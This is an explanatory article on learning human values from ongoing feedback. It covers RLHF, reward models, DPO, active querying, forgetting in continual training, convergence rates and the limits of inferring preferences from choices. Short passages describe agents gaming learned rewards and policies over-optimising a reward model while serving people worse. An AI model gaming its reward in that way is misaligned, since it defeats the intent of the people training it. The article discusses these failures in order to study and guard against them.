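# Learning Human Values from Ongoing Feedback: Methods, Failures and Evidence on Convergence

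## What it means to learn values from feedback

Value learning means estimating what people want or hold to be good from evidence such as their choices, ratings and corrections, instead of writing it down in advance. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the outputs of an AI system, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training moves the system towards outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, and can repeat the process with new judgments to update the estimate of what people want.

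### Why estimate instead of specify

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and a designer has to supply the formula for that reward. For a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where it is unclear how to build the formula from a robot's sensor readings. A designer can always write a rough formula, but the robot then learns to score well on it, which may not mean doing the task well. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collect cases of this, such as agents that pile up intermediate rewards and never reach the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. The same kind of failure in a care robot could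 injure someone.

Designers ask people to compare a system's answers because showing it what to do fails where the task is hard to perform. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For text, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone and politeness have no single correct answer to copy, and that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch.

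### Preferences and values

A preference, in this setting, is a choice between two outputs. A value is a standing reason behind many such choices. (Researchers in reinforcement learning also use "value" for a numerical estimate of future reward, and Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that papers do not always keep the two meanings apart.)

Suppose an assistant shows a user two answers about a train strike, and the user picks the brief one. That choice is a preference, which may or may not reflect a value. The user might have a lasting dislike of padding, which is a modest value. But the user might also have been late, or the long answer might have contained a mistake. Lambert points out that even the way a screen displays the options can shift the choice.

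*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, turns this into a general argument. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as honesty or health that both describe and evaluate. A single score for each option can record how someone traded these off, but not why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds a harder case, in which a model built only on choices equates addiction with authentic preference. Economists have ways to correct for this, such as leaving out choices made under addiction or adjusting for known biases. But deciding which choices to leave out requires an idea of what is good for the person, which the choices alone do not provide.

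The objection seems right, and it limits what anyone should claim for the method, but comparisons can still be informative. If the user picks brief answers both at home and at work, and on unrelated topics, a dislike of padding explains the choices better than haste does. *Full-Stack Alignment* favours "thick" models that represent values directly, but says they are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. According to Lambert, most practical work on RLHF aims to improve performance on particular skills and does not measure how well a model matches anyone's values.

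### The loop

A user asks an assistant what causes tides. The assistant gives two answers, one two sentences long and the other four paragraphs long, and the user marks the better one. The user is the *rater*, a term that also covers paid annotators, and the mark is a *pairwise comparison*.

Comparisons accumulate, and a *reward model* learns from them to give any answer a score that predicts how people would judge it. Developers often make one by taking a trained language model, removing its final layer and attaching a new one that outputs a single number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In words: the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's, and it rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In symbols, for a question $x$ and a scoring function $r$,

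$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, a two-point lead to 88%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

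Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. Suppose for simplicity that the user cares only about length and has picked the brief answer in 75 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting gap is $\ln(75/25)$, or about 1.10 points in favour of brief. Scores of 1.10 and 0 predict exactly the same choices as scores of 101.10 and 100, so, as Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons can determine only the gap between scores, not the scores themselves. A high score therefore does not show that an answer is good, because both answers about the tides might be poor and the user would still have picked one.

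The formula also assumes that raters almost never choose an answer that is much worse than the alternative. Real raters make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the choice, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater chose at random in any given comparison.

The last part is the *policy*, the model that produces the outputs, which here is the assistant itself. Further training adjusts the policy so that its answers score well on the reward model. Without a safeguard, this leads to *over-optimisation*, in which the policy's score keeps rising while its answers serve people worse. For example, a reward model that has seen only two-sentence and four-paragraph answers, and has learned to score shorter answers higher, may give its highest score to a one-word answer, a length nobody has judged. The standard precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from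 a reference model, usually the assistant as it was before this stage. Training then maximises the average score minus a constant times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from the reference model's.

The other precaution is to ask the user for new judgments. The assistant now produces some very short answers, the user rejects them, the reward model learns to score overly short answers lower, and the policy trains again. A *round* is one cycle of collecting judgments on the current policy, retraining the reward model and retraining the policy. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering feedback during training, instead of all at the start, improved performance and kept their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

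### From robots to written principles

Early work inferred goals from behaviour. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presented methods for recovering a reward function that would explain observed optimal behaviour. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem that has never been fully resolved. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours in 2011. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied this approach to large neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds each time. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this work was enough for most tasks, and people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. About an hour of it taught a simulated robot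 to do a backflip, a movement for which nobody had an obvious formula. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reported better summaries than those of models ten times larger trained without such feedback. In January 2022, the company's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that its InstructGPT models, trained with human feedback, were now the default on its API.

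Developers now use written principles and AI judges alongside preference data. OpenAI publishes its principles in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and uses the document in training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. Defaults about tone and style may shift with hints in the conversation, but defaults about truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction. These principles limit what the assistant may learn from feedback, so a user's reactions may teach it to give shorter answers but not to flatter the user.

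OpenAI argues that a goal like "be helpful and safe" does not tell even a highly capable model which trade-offs to make between values on which people disagree. In mathematics, by contrast, it says intelligence can often replace detailed rules because success has an objective test. The company also wants a text that outsiders can dispute.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values, led by faithfulness to human intent, and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, though other evidence also counts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to infer someone's preferences. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules and left style to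 adapt to what people prefer, so models now rely even more on learning whether to give brief or detailed answers.

OpenAI's new Model Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user asks for a brief answer, the assistant may mention that the subject has complications, but it should not write four paragraphs because it predicts that the user would come to like them. Mowshowitz welcomes much of the revision but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help in hard cases. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

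AI judges take over some of the comparing and grading. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's judgments replace some or all of the human ones. OpenAI also describes using a model, GPT-5 Thinking, for evaluation. The model receives the Spec as part of its instructions and grades answers against it. To test the scoring guides behind the grades, the researchers wrote sample answers, had people label each one compliant or not, and checked whether the grader agreed. People still supplied the standard, but when the grader disagreed with a label, the researchers looked again, because the fault could lie in the guide, the grader or the label.

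### Three senses of convergence

Saying that the estimate converges as feedback keeps arriving can mean that it settles, that it approaches a fixed truth, or that it keeps up with a person who changes. An estimate that approaches a fixed truth must also settle, but an estimate can settle on a wrong value, and neither property guarantees that it will keep up with a person who changes. Here $\hat d_t$ is the estimated gap between brief and detailed answers in month $t$, and $d_t$ is the true gap, with positive numbers favouring brief answers.

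- *Settling*: the estimate stops changing, so that $\hat d_{t+1} - \hat d_t$ shrinks to zero.
- *Reaching the truth*: the true gap is some fixed $d$, and $\hat d_t$ approaches it.
- *Tracking*: the true gap moves, and the distance $|\hat d_t - d_t|$ stays small all the same.

An estimate can settle on the wrong value. Suppose a user rates answers only on a phone on the way to work, and picks the brief answer over the detailed one three times in four. After 100 comparisons the estimated gap is about 1.10, give or take 0.23 (one standard error, the typical size of the chance error). After 10,000 it is still about 1.10, give or take 0.02, so by any ordinary test it has settled. But suppose the user would choose the detailed answer seven times in ten after using both at a desk, and the assistant is meant to learn this considered choice. The true gap is then $\ln(30/70)$, or about −0.85. The estimate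 has the wrong sign, and more comparisons made on the way to work will not correct it.

An estimate can also become outdated. Suppose this time that the user really does prefer brief answers three times in four, and that 750 of 1,000 comparisons favor them. The user then starts a course in an unfamiliar subject and now prefers detail seven times in ten. Over the next month, 30 of 100 new comparisons favor brief answers. Pooling them with the old ones gives 780 out of 1,100, so the estimated gap falls only from 1.10 to 0.89. The true gap is now −0.85, so the assistant keeps giving short answers to a user who usually prefers detail.

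Cases like this are probably common. Lambert contrasts the stable rewards that reinforcement learning assumes with human preferences, which drift constantly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) observes that current methods for training language models on preferences treat those preferences as static and the same for everyone. If the assistant gives old comparisons less weight, its estimate can follow the user into the new course, but it will also shift with every run of chance choices. Where preferences drift, it is a bad sign if the estimate settles permanently, because it can then no longer follow changes in what the user prefers.

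Settling is also the only one of the three that a developer can check from the estimates alone. Checking the other two, reaching the truth and tracking, requires comparing the estimates with the true preferences. Christiano and colleagues had the true preferences in some of their experiments because they replaced the human rater with a program that always chose the clip with the higher real reward. The backflip task had no real reward, so they had to ask a person whether the result looked right.

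## Updating the estimate with each new judgment

Researchers have two main ways to update the estimate when the user marks the brief answer about tides as better. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every hypothesis about the user and revises them all. A neural reward model keeps a single set of scores and shifts them a little.

### A Bayesian learner

Suppose there are only two hypotheses: the user's score for brevity is either +1 or −1, so a brief answer scores one point more or one point less than a detailed one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a user with a score of +1 picks the brief answer 73% of the time, and a user with a score of −1 picks it 27% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by the ratio of these two chances, which is exactly $e$, or about 2.72:

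$$\frac{P(+1\mid \text{brief})}{P(-1\mid \text{brief})}=\frac{P(+1)}{P(-1)}\times\frac{\sigma(1)}{\sigma(-1)}=\frac{P(+1)}{P(-1)}\times e.$$

Each choice of the detailed answer divides the odds by $e$. A learner that starts with even odds and sees 7 brief and 3 detailed choices ends with odds of $e^{7-3}=e^4$, or about 55 to 1, which is a 98.2% probability that the user prefers brevity. The order of the choices makes no difference. The learner can discard the ten choices and keep only the odds, because the next choice just multiplies or divides them by $e$. As the learner becomes surer, each choice changes the probability less. The first brief choice raises it from 50% to 73%, while one more after the ten would raise it from 98.2% to 99.3%.

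The 98% depends on which hypotheses the learner considers. A user who picks the brief answer 52 times out of 100 has also made four more brief choices than detailed ones, so the odds are again 55 to 1, although this user hardly cares about length. Neither +1 nor −1 fits this user, but the learner considers only those two gaps. A learner could instead allow every possible gap, starting from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point. Then 7 brief choices out of 10 would give a probability of about 86% that the user prefers brevity at all, and 52 out of 100 would give about 65%.

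A realistic learner must consider tone, detail, accuracy and much else at once, which makes exact calculation impractical. *Preference Construction* (2025) uses a variational method, which replaces the exact probabilities with a simpler distribution and refits it after every answer. *GUIDE* (2026) keeps a large sample of candidate preference settings and adjusts the weight of each.

### A neural reward model

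A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. Training changes them to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted what people chose. For a question $x$ where the rater chose answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

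This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_w)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

Training takes a small step the opposite way, which raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is proportional to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, one minus the predicted probability of the observed choice. This factor is 0.5 if the two answers had equal scores. If the chosen answer trailed by two points, the factor is 0.88, but if it already led by two points, the factor is only 0.12 because the predicted probability of that choice was already high.

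These steps lead to the right gap if the user is consistent on average. If a user picks the brief answer three times in four, each of those picks raises the gap by $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, and each pick of the other answer lowers it by $\sigma(\Delta)$. These changes cancel out on average when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.75$, at the gap of 1.10 points from the earlier example. But if the user picks the brief answer every time, every step raises the gap, so it keeps growing for as long as training continues.

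Unlike the Bayesian learner, the reward model keeps no record of how sure it should be. A Bayesian learner that allows every possible gap moves its estimate by roughly the same factor as the reward model, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, multiplied by the estimate's variance. Because the variance shrinks as comparisons accumulate, a surprising choice moves the estimate far less after a thousand comparisons than after ten. The reward model's step depends instead on a learning rate that the developer sets.

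A single judgment also changes the scores of answers that nobody compared. Liu and colleagues describe a simplified reward model that computes a score as a weighted sum of features, with 4,096 features coming from the language model Llama 7B. A comparison shifts each weight in proportion to how much the two answers differ on that feature. If the brief answer about tides was also the friendlier one, the weights for both brevity and friendliness rise, and a long, friendly answer about taxes will now score a little higher. Only further comparisons, in which length and tone vary separately, can show which the user cared about.

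### Comparisons, ratings, corrections and free text

Developers mostly ask for comparisons, because judging answers is easier than writing them, but a comparison yields at most one bit of information. Some interfaces also have raters record how much better the chosen answer is. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, describes how Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale for this but reduced each rating to a win or loss to train the reward model.

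Rating a single answer, for example with one to five stars or a thumbs up, takes less reading than comparing answers. Ratings can also show that every answer was poor, which comparisons cannot. But people use scales differently, so one user's four may be another's three. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as additional information. A developer can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

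Corrections and free text can explain what was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on users' follow-up messages alone. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method shows the complaint to the same model and measures how it changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the original answer:

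$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model first gave to token $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability it gives to the same token once it has seen the complaint. Training then makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If the message has nothing to do with the answer, $A_i$ is close to zero and the model barely changes. After training on 14,000 real conversations, the model Qwen3-8B followed instructions correctly 85.0% of the time on a standard test, up from 83.9%.

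The method learned a single user's tastes much faster. After 200 interactions with a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers, a smaller model beat its original version in over 95% of comparisons. However, another language model both played the user and judged the answers, and real users are less consistent. The researchers also warn that the method cannot tell an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

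A designer can combine different kinds of feedback. *GUIDE* converts both structured answers and free-text statements into evidence about the same set of candidate preferences. In the two-hypothesis example, a message such as "keep it short" might multiply the odds by 20, about as much as choosing the brief option three times in a row. That number is hard to choose because there is no equivalent of the Bradley–Terry formula for calculating it from a message.

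### A reward model or direct preference optimization

With a separate reward model, each new batch of judgments requires two rounds of training, one for the reward model and one for the policy. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Liu and colleagues show how it follows from the ordinary method. The goal of RLHF is a high average score minus a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that achieves this goal exactly is

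$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels in the gap between their scores. DPO puts that gap into the Bradley–Terry loss:

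$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big),\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The policy now serves as its own reward model. An answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. Each update is again proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the observed choice.

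For the user who picks the brief answer three times in four, the gap is 1.10 points. With $\beta=0.5$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a brief answer by $e^{1.10/0.5}$, or about 9. If the reference model wrote brief and detailed answers equally often, the new policy writes brief ones 90% of the time, although the user prefers them only 75% of the time. A larger $\beta$ would keep the policy closer to an even split.

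DPO is simpler and takes less computation because it removes the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent people's preferences well, and that a separate reward model can do better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions behind DPO's formula are wrong. A reward model can also score new answers that nobody has judged, so the policy can keep training between batches of feedback.

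### Random questions or uncertain ones

Human judgments are expensive, so a designer may want to ask raters only the most useful questions. If $p$ is the predicted chance that the rater picks a given answer, the information in the reply is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 when the two answers' scores are equal, 0.10 when one leads by two points, and 0.05 when it leads by three. Liu and colleagues show that the information also grows with the square of the difference between the answers' features. Comparing two nearly identical answers therefore yields little information, even though $p$ is close to 0.5.

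A Bayesian learner can calculate how much each question is expected to reduce its uncertainty and ask the one that would reduce it most, as the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does when it shows a person two possible movements. In the example with two hypotheses, the first question about brevity is expected to provide 0.16 bits of information. After 7 brief and 3 detailed choices, another is expected to provide only 0.01 bits, so the learner should ask about something else, such as tone. Language models need rules that require less computation. *CoAct* (2026) describes one rule that selects pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to even, and another that selects questions on which the model's own predictions are most uncertain.

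Experiments have produced mixed results on whether choosing which questions to ask is worth the effort. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) estimates the quality of answers from several families of models, along with the uncertainty of each estimate, and uses these to pick which two answers to compare. It matched or beat earlier methods with one-sixth of the data. *BED-LLM* (2025) chose questions about films for 200 simulated users, and its recommendations earned higher ratings than those based on simpler ways of choosing questions. However, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over random choice when a model trains by DPO on comparisons of its own answers. That study tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used simulated raters in its main experiments. With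 judgments from real people, none of the methods it tested did better with chosen questions than with random ones.

The result with real people deserves the most weight, though it comes from a side experiment in which every method predicted the judgments poorly. The formulas treat a close call as informative on the assumption that the rater's reply still follows the scores. But two answers that a model scores almost equally may also look alike to the rater, who then picks more or less at random. Choosing questions deliberately probably helps most when the learner gets only a few answers from one person, or when most pairs are uninformative. A developer with thousands of varied comparisons may lose little by choosing pairs at random.

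### Continuing from the last model, and forgetting

A developer with new comparisons can retrain from scratch on everything collected so far, or continue from the last model using only the new comparisons. Retraining treats old and new comparisons the same, whatever order they arrived in. But it takes far more computing and requires keeping all the old data, which privacy concerns may prevent, as *COPF* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) points out.

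Continuing training takes less computation but can cause *forgetting*, in which learning new preferences erases old ones that people still hold. The Bayesian learner avoids this because its odds of 55 to 1 already include everything it could learn from the ten old choices. A network's parameters don't summarize past data this completely. Suppose a reward model has learned that the user wants brief answers to factual questions, and then trains for a month only on comparisons of essays, where the user wants detail. Training on essays changes some parameters that the model also uses to score factual answers. It then gives brief factual answers lower scores, and there are no factual comparisons to correct the error.

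Developers who start a new DPO run from the last model often use that model as the new reference too. The KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each run but not how far it moves over many runs. In *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) chained three DPO runs in this way on programming problems, with one chain for each of five methods of choosing the training settings. The best score was lower in the last run than in the first in four of the five chains. This is weak evidence of harm, because each chain ran only once and the problems went from easy to medium difficulty. In a small repeat with up to three runs per method, two methods declined, two stayed level and one improved, and the differences between methods could have been due to chance.

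COPF (Continual Optimal Policy Fitting) tries to prevent forgetting by giving the policy a fixed target for each question, and keeping some of the old targets. It works in four steps:

1. It gives each answer a score according to its rank. With two answers, the preferred one gets +0.5 and the other −0.5.
2. It combines these scores with the previous policy $\pi_{t-1}$ to get a target probability for each answer, counting only the set $Y$ of answers that people ranked:

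$$P_t^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'\in Y}\pi_{t-1}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

3. It trains the policy to match the target. If the previous policy was evenly split and $\beta=1$, the target for the preferred answer is 73%.
4. It stores 1% of the old examples with their targets, and during later training it penalises the policy for moving away from them.

DPO has no such target. If every stored comparison has a clear winner, DPO widens the gap further each time it trains on a comparison again. By the formula Zhang and colleagues give, the weighting factor in DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so the gap grows more and more slowly. They write that the factor grows, which contradicts their formula.

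COPR (Continual Optimal Policy Regularization), which Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, developed from COPF, replaces the fixed penalty with an adjustable one. Before a new task, it measures the distance $d$ between the current policy and the stored targets. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[J_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\,(J_{\text{old}}(\theta)-d)\big],$$

where $J_{\text{new}}$ and $J_{\text{old}}$ are the policy's distances from the new and the old targets. If the policy moves further from the old targets than $d$, the weight $\lambda$ rises and pulls it back. Once the policy is within the limit again, $\lambda$ falls.

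Both methods faced the same three tasks in order: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising posts from the website Reddit, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. A separate model scored each task from 0 to 1. The researchers reported the average score after the last task and a measure of forgetting called backward transfer. If $a_{k,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after training on task $k$, this is

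$$\text{BWT}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{3,1}-a_{1,1})+(a_{3,2}-a_{2,2})\big],$$

the average change on earlier tasks since the policy learned them. A negative number means forgetting. COPF finished with an average of 0.864, and its scores on earlier tasks rose by 0.007. DPO with a similar penalty for leaving the old targets averaged 0.848, and its earlier scores fell by 0.026.

The COPR experiments used Llama-7B and stored 5% of the old examples. The table includes a ranking method called RRHF, which trains the policy only until the policy assigns the preferred answer a higher probability than the other.

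| Method | Average score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining on all data | 0.786 | not reported |
| COPR | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| DPO with stored examples | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| RRHF with stored examples | 0.725 | −0.011 |
| COPR without the limit on old tasks | 0.712 | −0.056 |

COPR came close to full retraining, whose own scores varied by 0.04 to 0.07 per task. Removing the limit on old tasks lowered its performance most. RRHF forgot less than COPR but scored lower overall, so low forgetting alone doesn't show that a method learns well. An earlier version of the paper, *COPR* (2024), varied the order of the tasks. The average score stayed between 0.76 and 0.78, which supports the paper's description of the method as robust, but the loss on earlier tasks ranged from 0.006 to 0.049 depending on the order.

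These tests measure whether a policy can learn three different jobs without losing the earlier ones, but not how it handles a user who changes their mind about the same job. In that case, the stored targets would hold the policy to a preference the user has given up, unless the developer deleted them or gave recent data more weight.

How much a policy forgets also depends on how compatible the old and new preferences are. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B by DPO on one goal and then on another, without storing any old examples. They measured how much more the policy favoured the preferred answers than the original model did. When they trained on helpfulness and then harmlessness, the helpfulness margin fell by 69%. In the opposite order, the harmlessness margin fell by only 24%. Training on either instruction following or honesty, by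 contrast, improved both.

The policy seems to drift away from old preferences because nothing in the new training preserves them, which would explain why storing even a few old examples helps. Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the new training pushes directly against the old by comparing the gradients for the two goals, and found them almost exactly at right angles in every case. But they trained only about 1% of the model's parameters, and they call this evidence suggestive.

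Kleine Buening and colleagues also found that a model can accumulate compatible preferences. They introduced three such preferences to one model, one after another, for 500 interactions each, and the earlier ones remained strong without any stored examples. When they instead reversed a simulated user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour to match.

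## When more feedback leads to the truth, and when it does not

As comparisons accumulate, the estimate converges to the truth if four conditions hold. People's preferences must stay fixed, they must choose in the way the learner assumes, the learner's model must be able to represent what they want, and the comparisons must cover the answers that matter. Statisticians can then calculate how fast the error shrinks.

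### Four times the data for half the error

For a single gap, such as the one between brief and detailed answers, the calculation is short. If the user picks the brief answer with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimated gap after $n$ comparisons is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

For the user who picks the brief answer three times in four, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.12 after 400. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and gaining one more decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many.

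Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the equivalent result for a reward model with many features. They assume that the true score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with true weights $\theta^*$. The learner picks the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the observed choices most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

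$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^{\top},$$

where $z_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$. The constant $C$ grows steeply with the largest gap the model allows, because a comparison that nearly always goes the same way carries little information. Twice as many features need roughly twice as many comparisons.

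The coverage condition enters through the subscript $\Sigma$, which means that a mistake in a feature's weight counts as error only to the extent that the compared answers differed on that feature. If both answers in every pair had the same tone, a wrong weight on tone would add nothing to the measured error. A policy that then started to vary its tone would be relying on a weight that no comparison had tested.

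Gaps in coverage can lead to a poor policy even when the data cover the best answers well. Suppose raters compare brief and detailed answers thousands of times but see a one-line joke only once, and happen to choose it. Maximum likelihood gives the joke as high a score as the model allows, and further comparisons of brief and detailed answers do little to lower it. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible actions in which a policy that takes the highest-scoring action falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons $n$ becomes. They propose a pessimistic method instead, in which the learner keeps every set of weights that is still plausible given the data, scores each policy using the weights least favorable to it, and picks the policy with the highest score. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and they prove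 that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The calculation is impractical for neural networks, but they see the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model as a rough substitute.

That penalty can also make the policy improve faster than the scores do. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes proofs that, with a KL penalty and suitable coverage, halving a policy's shortfall takes only about twice the data. The penalised objective is nearly flat around its best policy, so a small error in the scores creates a shortfall of only about the square of that error.

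None of this is guaranteed to hold for the reward models that developers train. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) warns that the bound does not automatically apply when a network learns its features and weights together, as most reward models do. Lambert complains more broadly, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, that RLHF adopted the optimisers of reinforcement learning without the guarantees. Besides drifting, preferences on complex matters can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The square-root rule is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much extra data can normally improve the scores.

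### What comparisons cannot determine

Even unlimited comparisons reveal only the gaps between the scores of answers to the same question. A reward model can add the same amount to the score of every answer to one question, and a different amount for each question, without changing any prediction. Two answers about tides might score 1.10 and 0, while two answers about taxes that are just as good score 51.10 and 50. This does no harm when the policy only chooses among answers to the same question, but an absolute standard, such as a minimum average score for safety, means nothing until someone fixes the zero point. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* points out that requiring a set improvement over an existing policy avoids the problem, because the unknown amounts cancel.

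A more serious ambiguity concerns why people chose as they did. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater who has limited time and does not notice everything. The log-odds of a choice, meaning the logarithm of the odds, are

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap the rater would see after full consideration, $\beta$ is how much attention the rater pays to it, and $\eta$ is a habit or default that has nothing to do with it. A user who picks the brief answer three times in four has log-odds of 1.10. Several explanations fit this equally well:

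| Considered gap $\Delta$ | Attention $\beta$ | Habit $\eta$ | Predicted share of brief choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 2.20 | 0.5 | 0 | 75% |
| −0.85 | 1 | 1.95 | 75% |

The last row describes a user who rates answers on a phone on the way to work but would prefer the more detailed answer after using both at a desk. Xing proves that, whatever the user's considered preferences are, some mixture of attention and habit reproduces the observed choices exactly. Neither more choices of the same kind nor a larger network can separate these explanations. Other evidence might, such as how long people take to answer and where they look, both of which Xing examines.

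Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, push the difficulty to its limit. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. They let this observer know in advance what the person would do in every situation, so the problem cannot be a lack of data. Suppose a user always picks the brief answer. At least three accounts fit:

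- The user wants brief answers and chooses well.
- The user wants detailed answers and always chooses the opposite of what they want.
- The user wants nothing in particular and picks brief answers out of habit.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Given a program for the true explanation, a programmer can reverse both what the person wants and how the planner uses it. The reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly longer. The explanation based on pure habit is probably shorter than the true one, because a realistic explanation has to specify each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they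 will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity would then favour an explanation in which the person has no values at all. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the point about reversal, provided the programming language is a reasonable one. They only conjecture that a realistic explanation must be complex, though they give several arguments for it.

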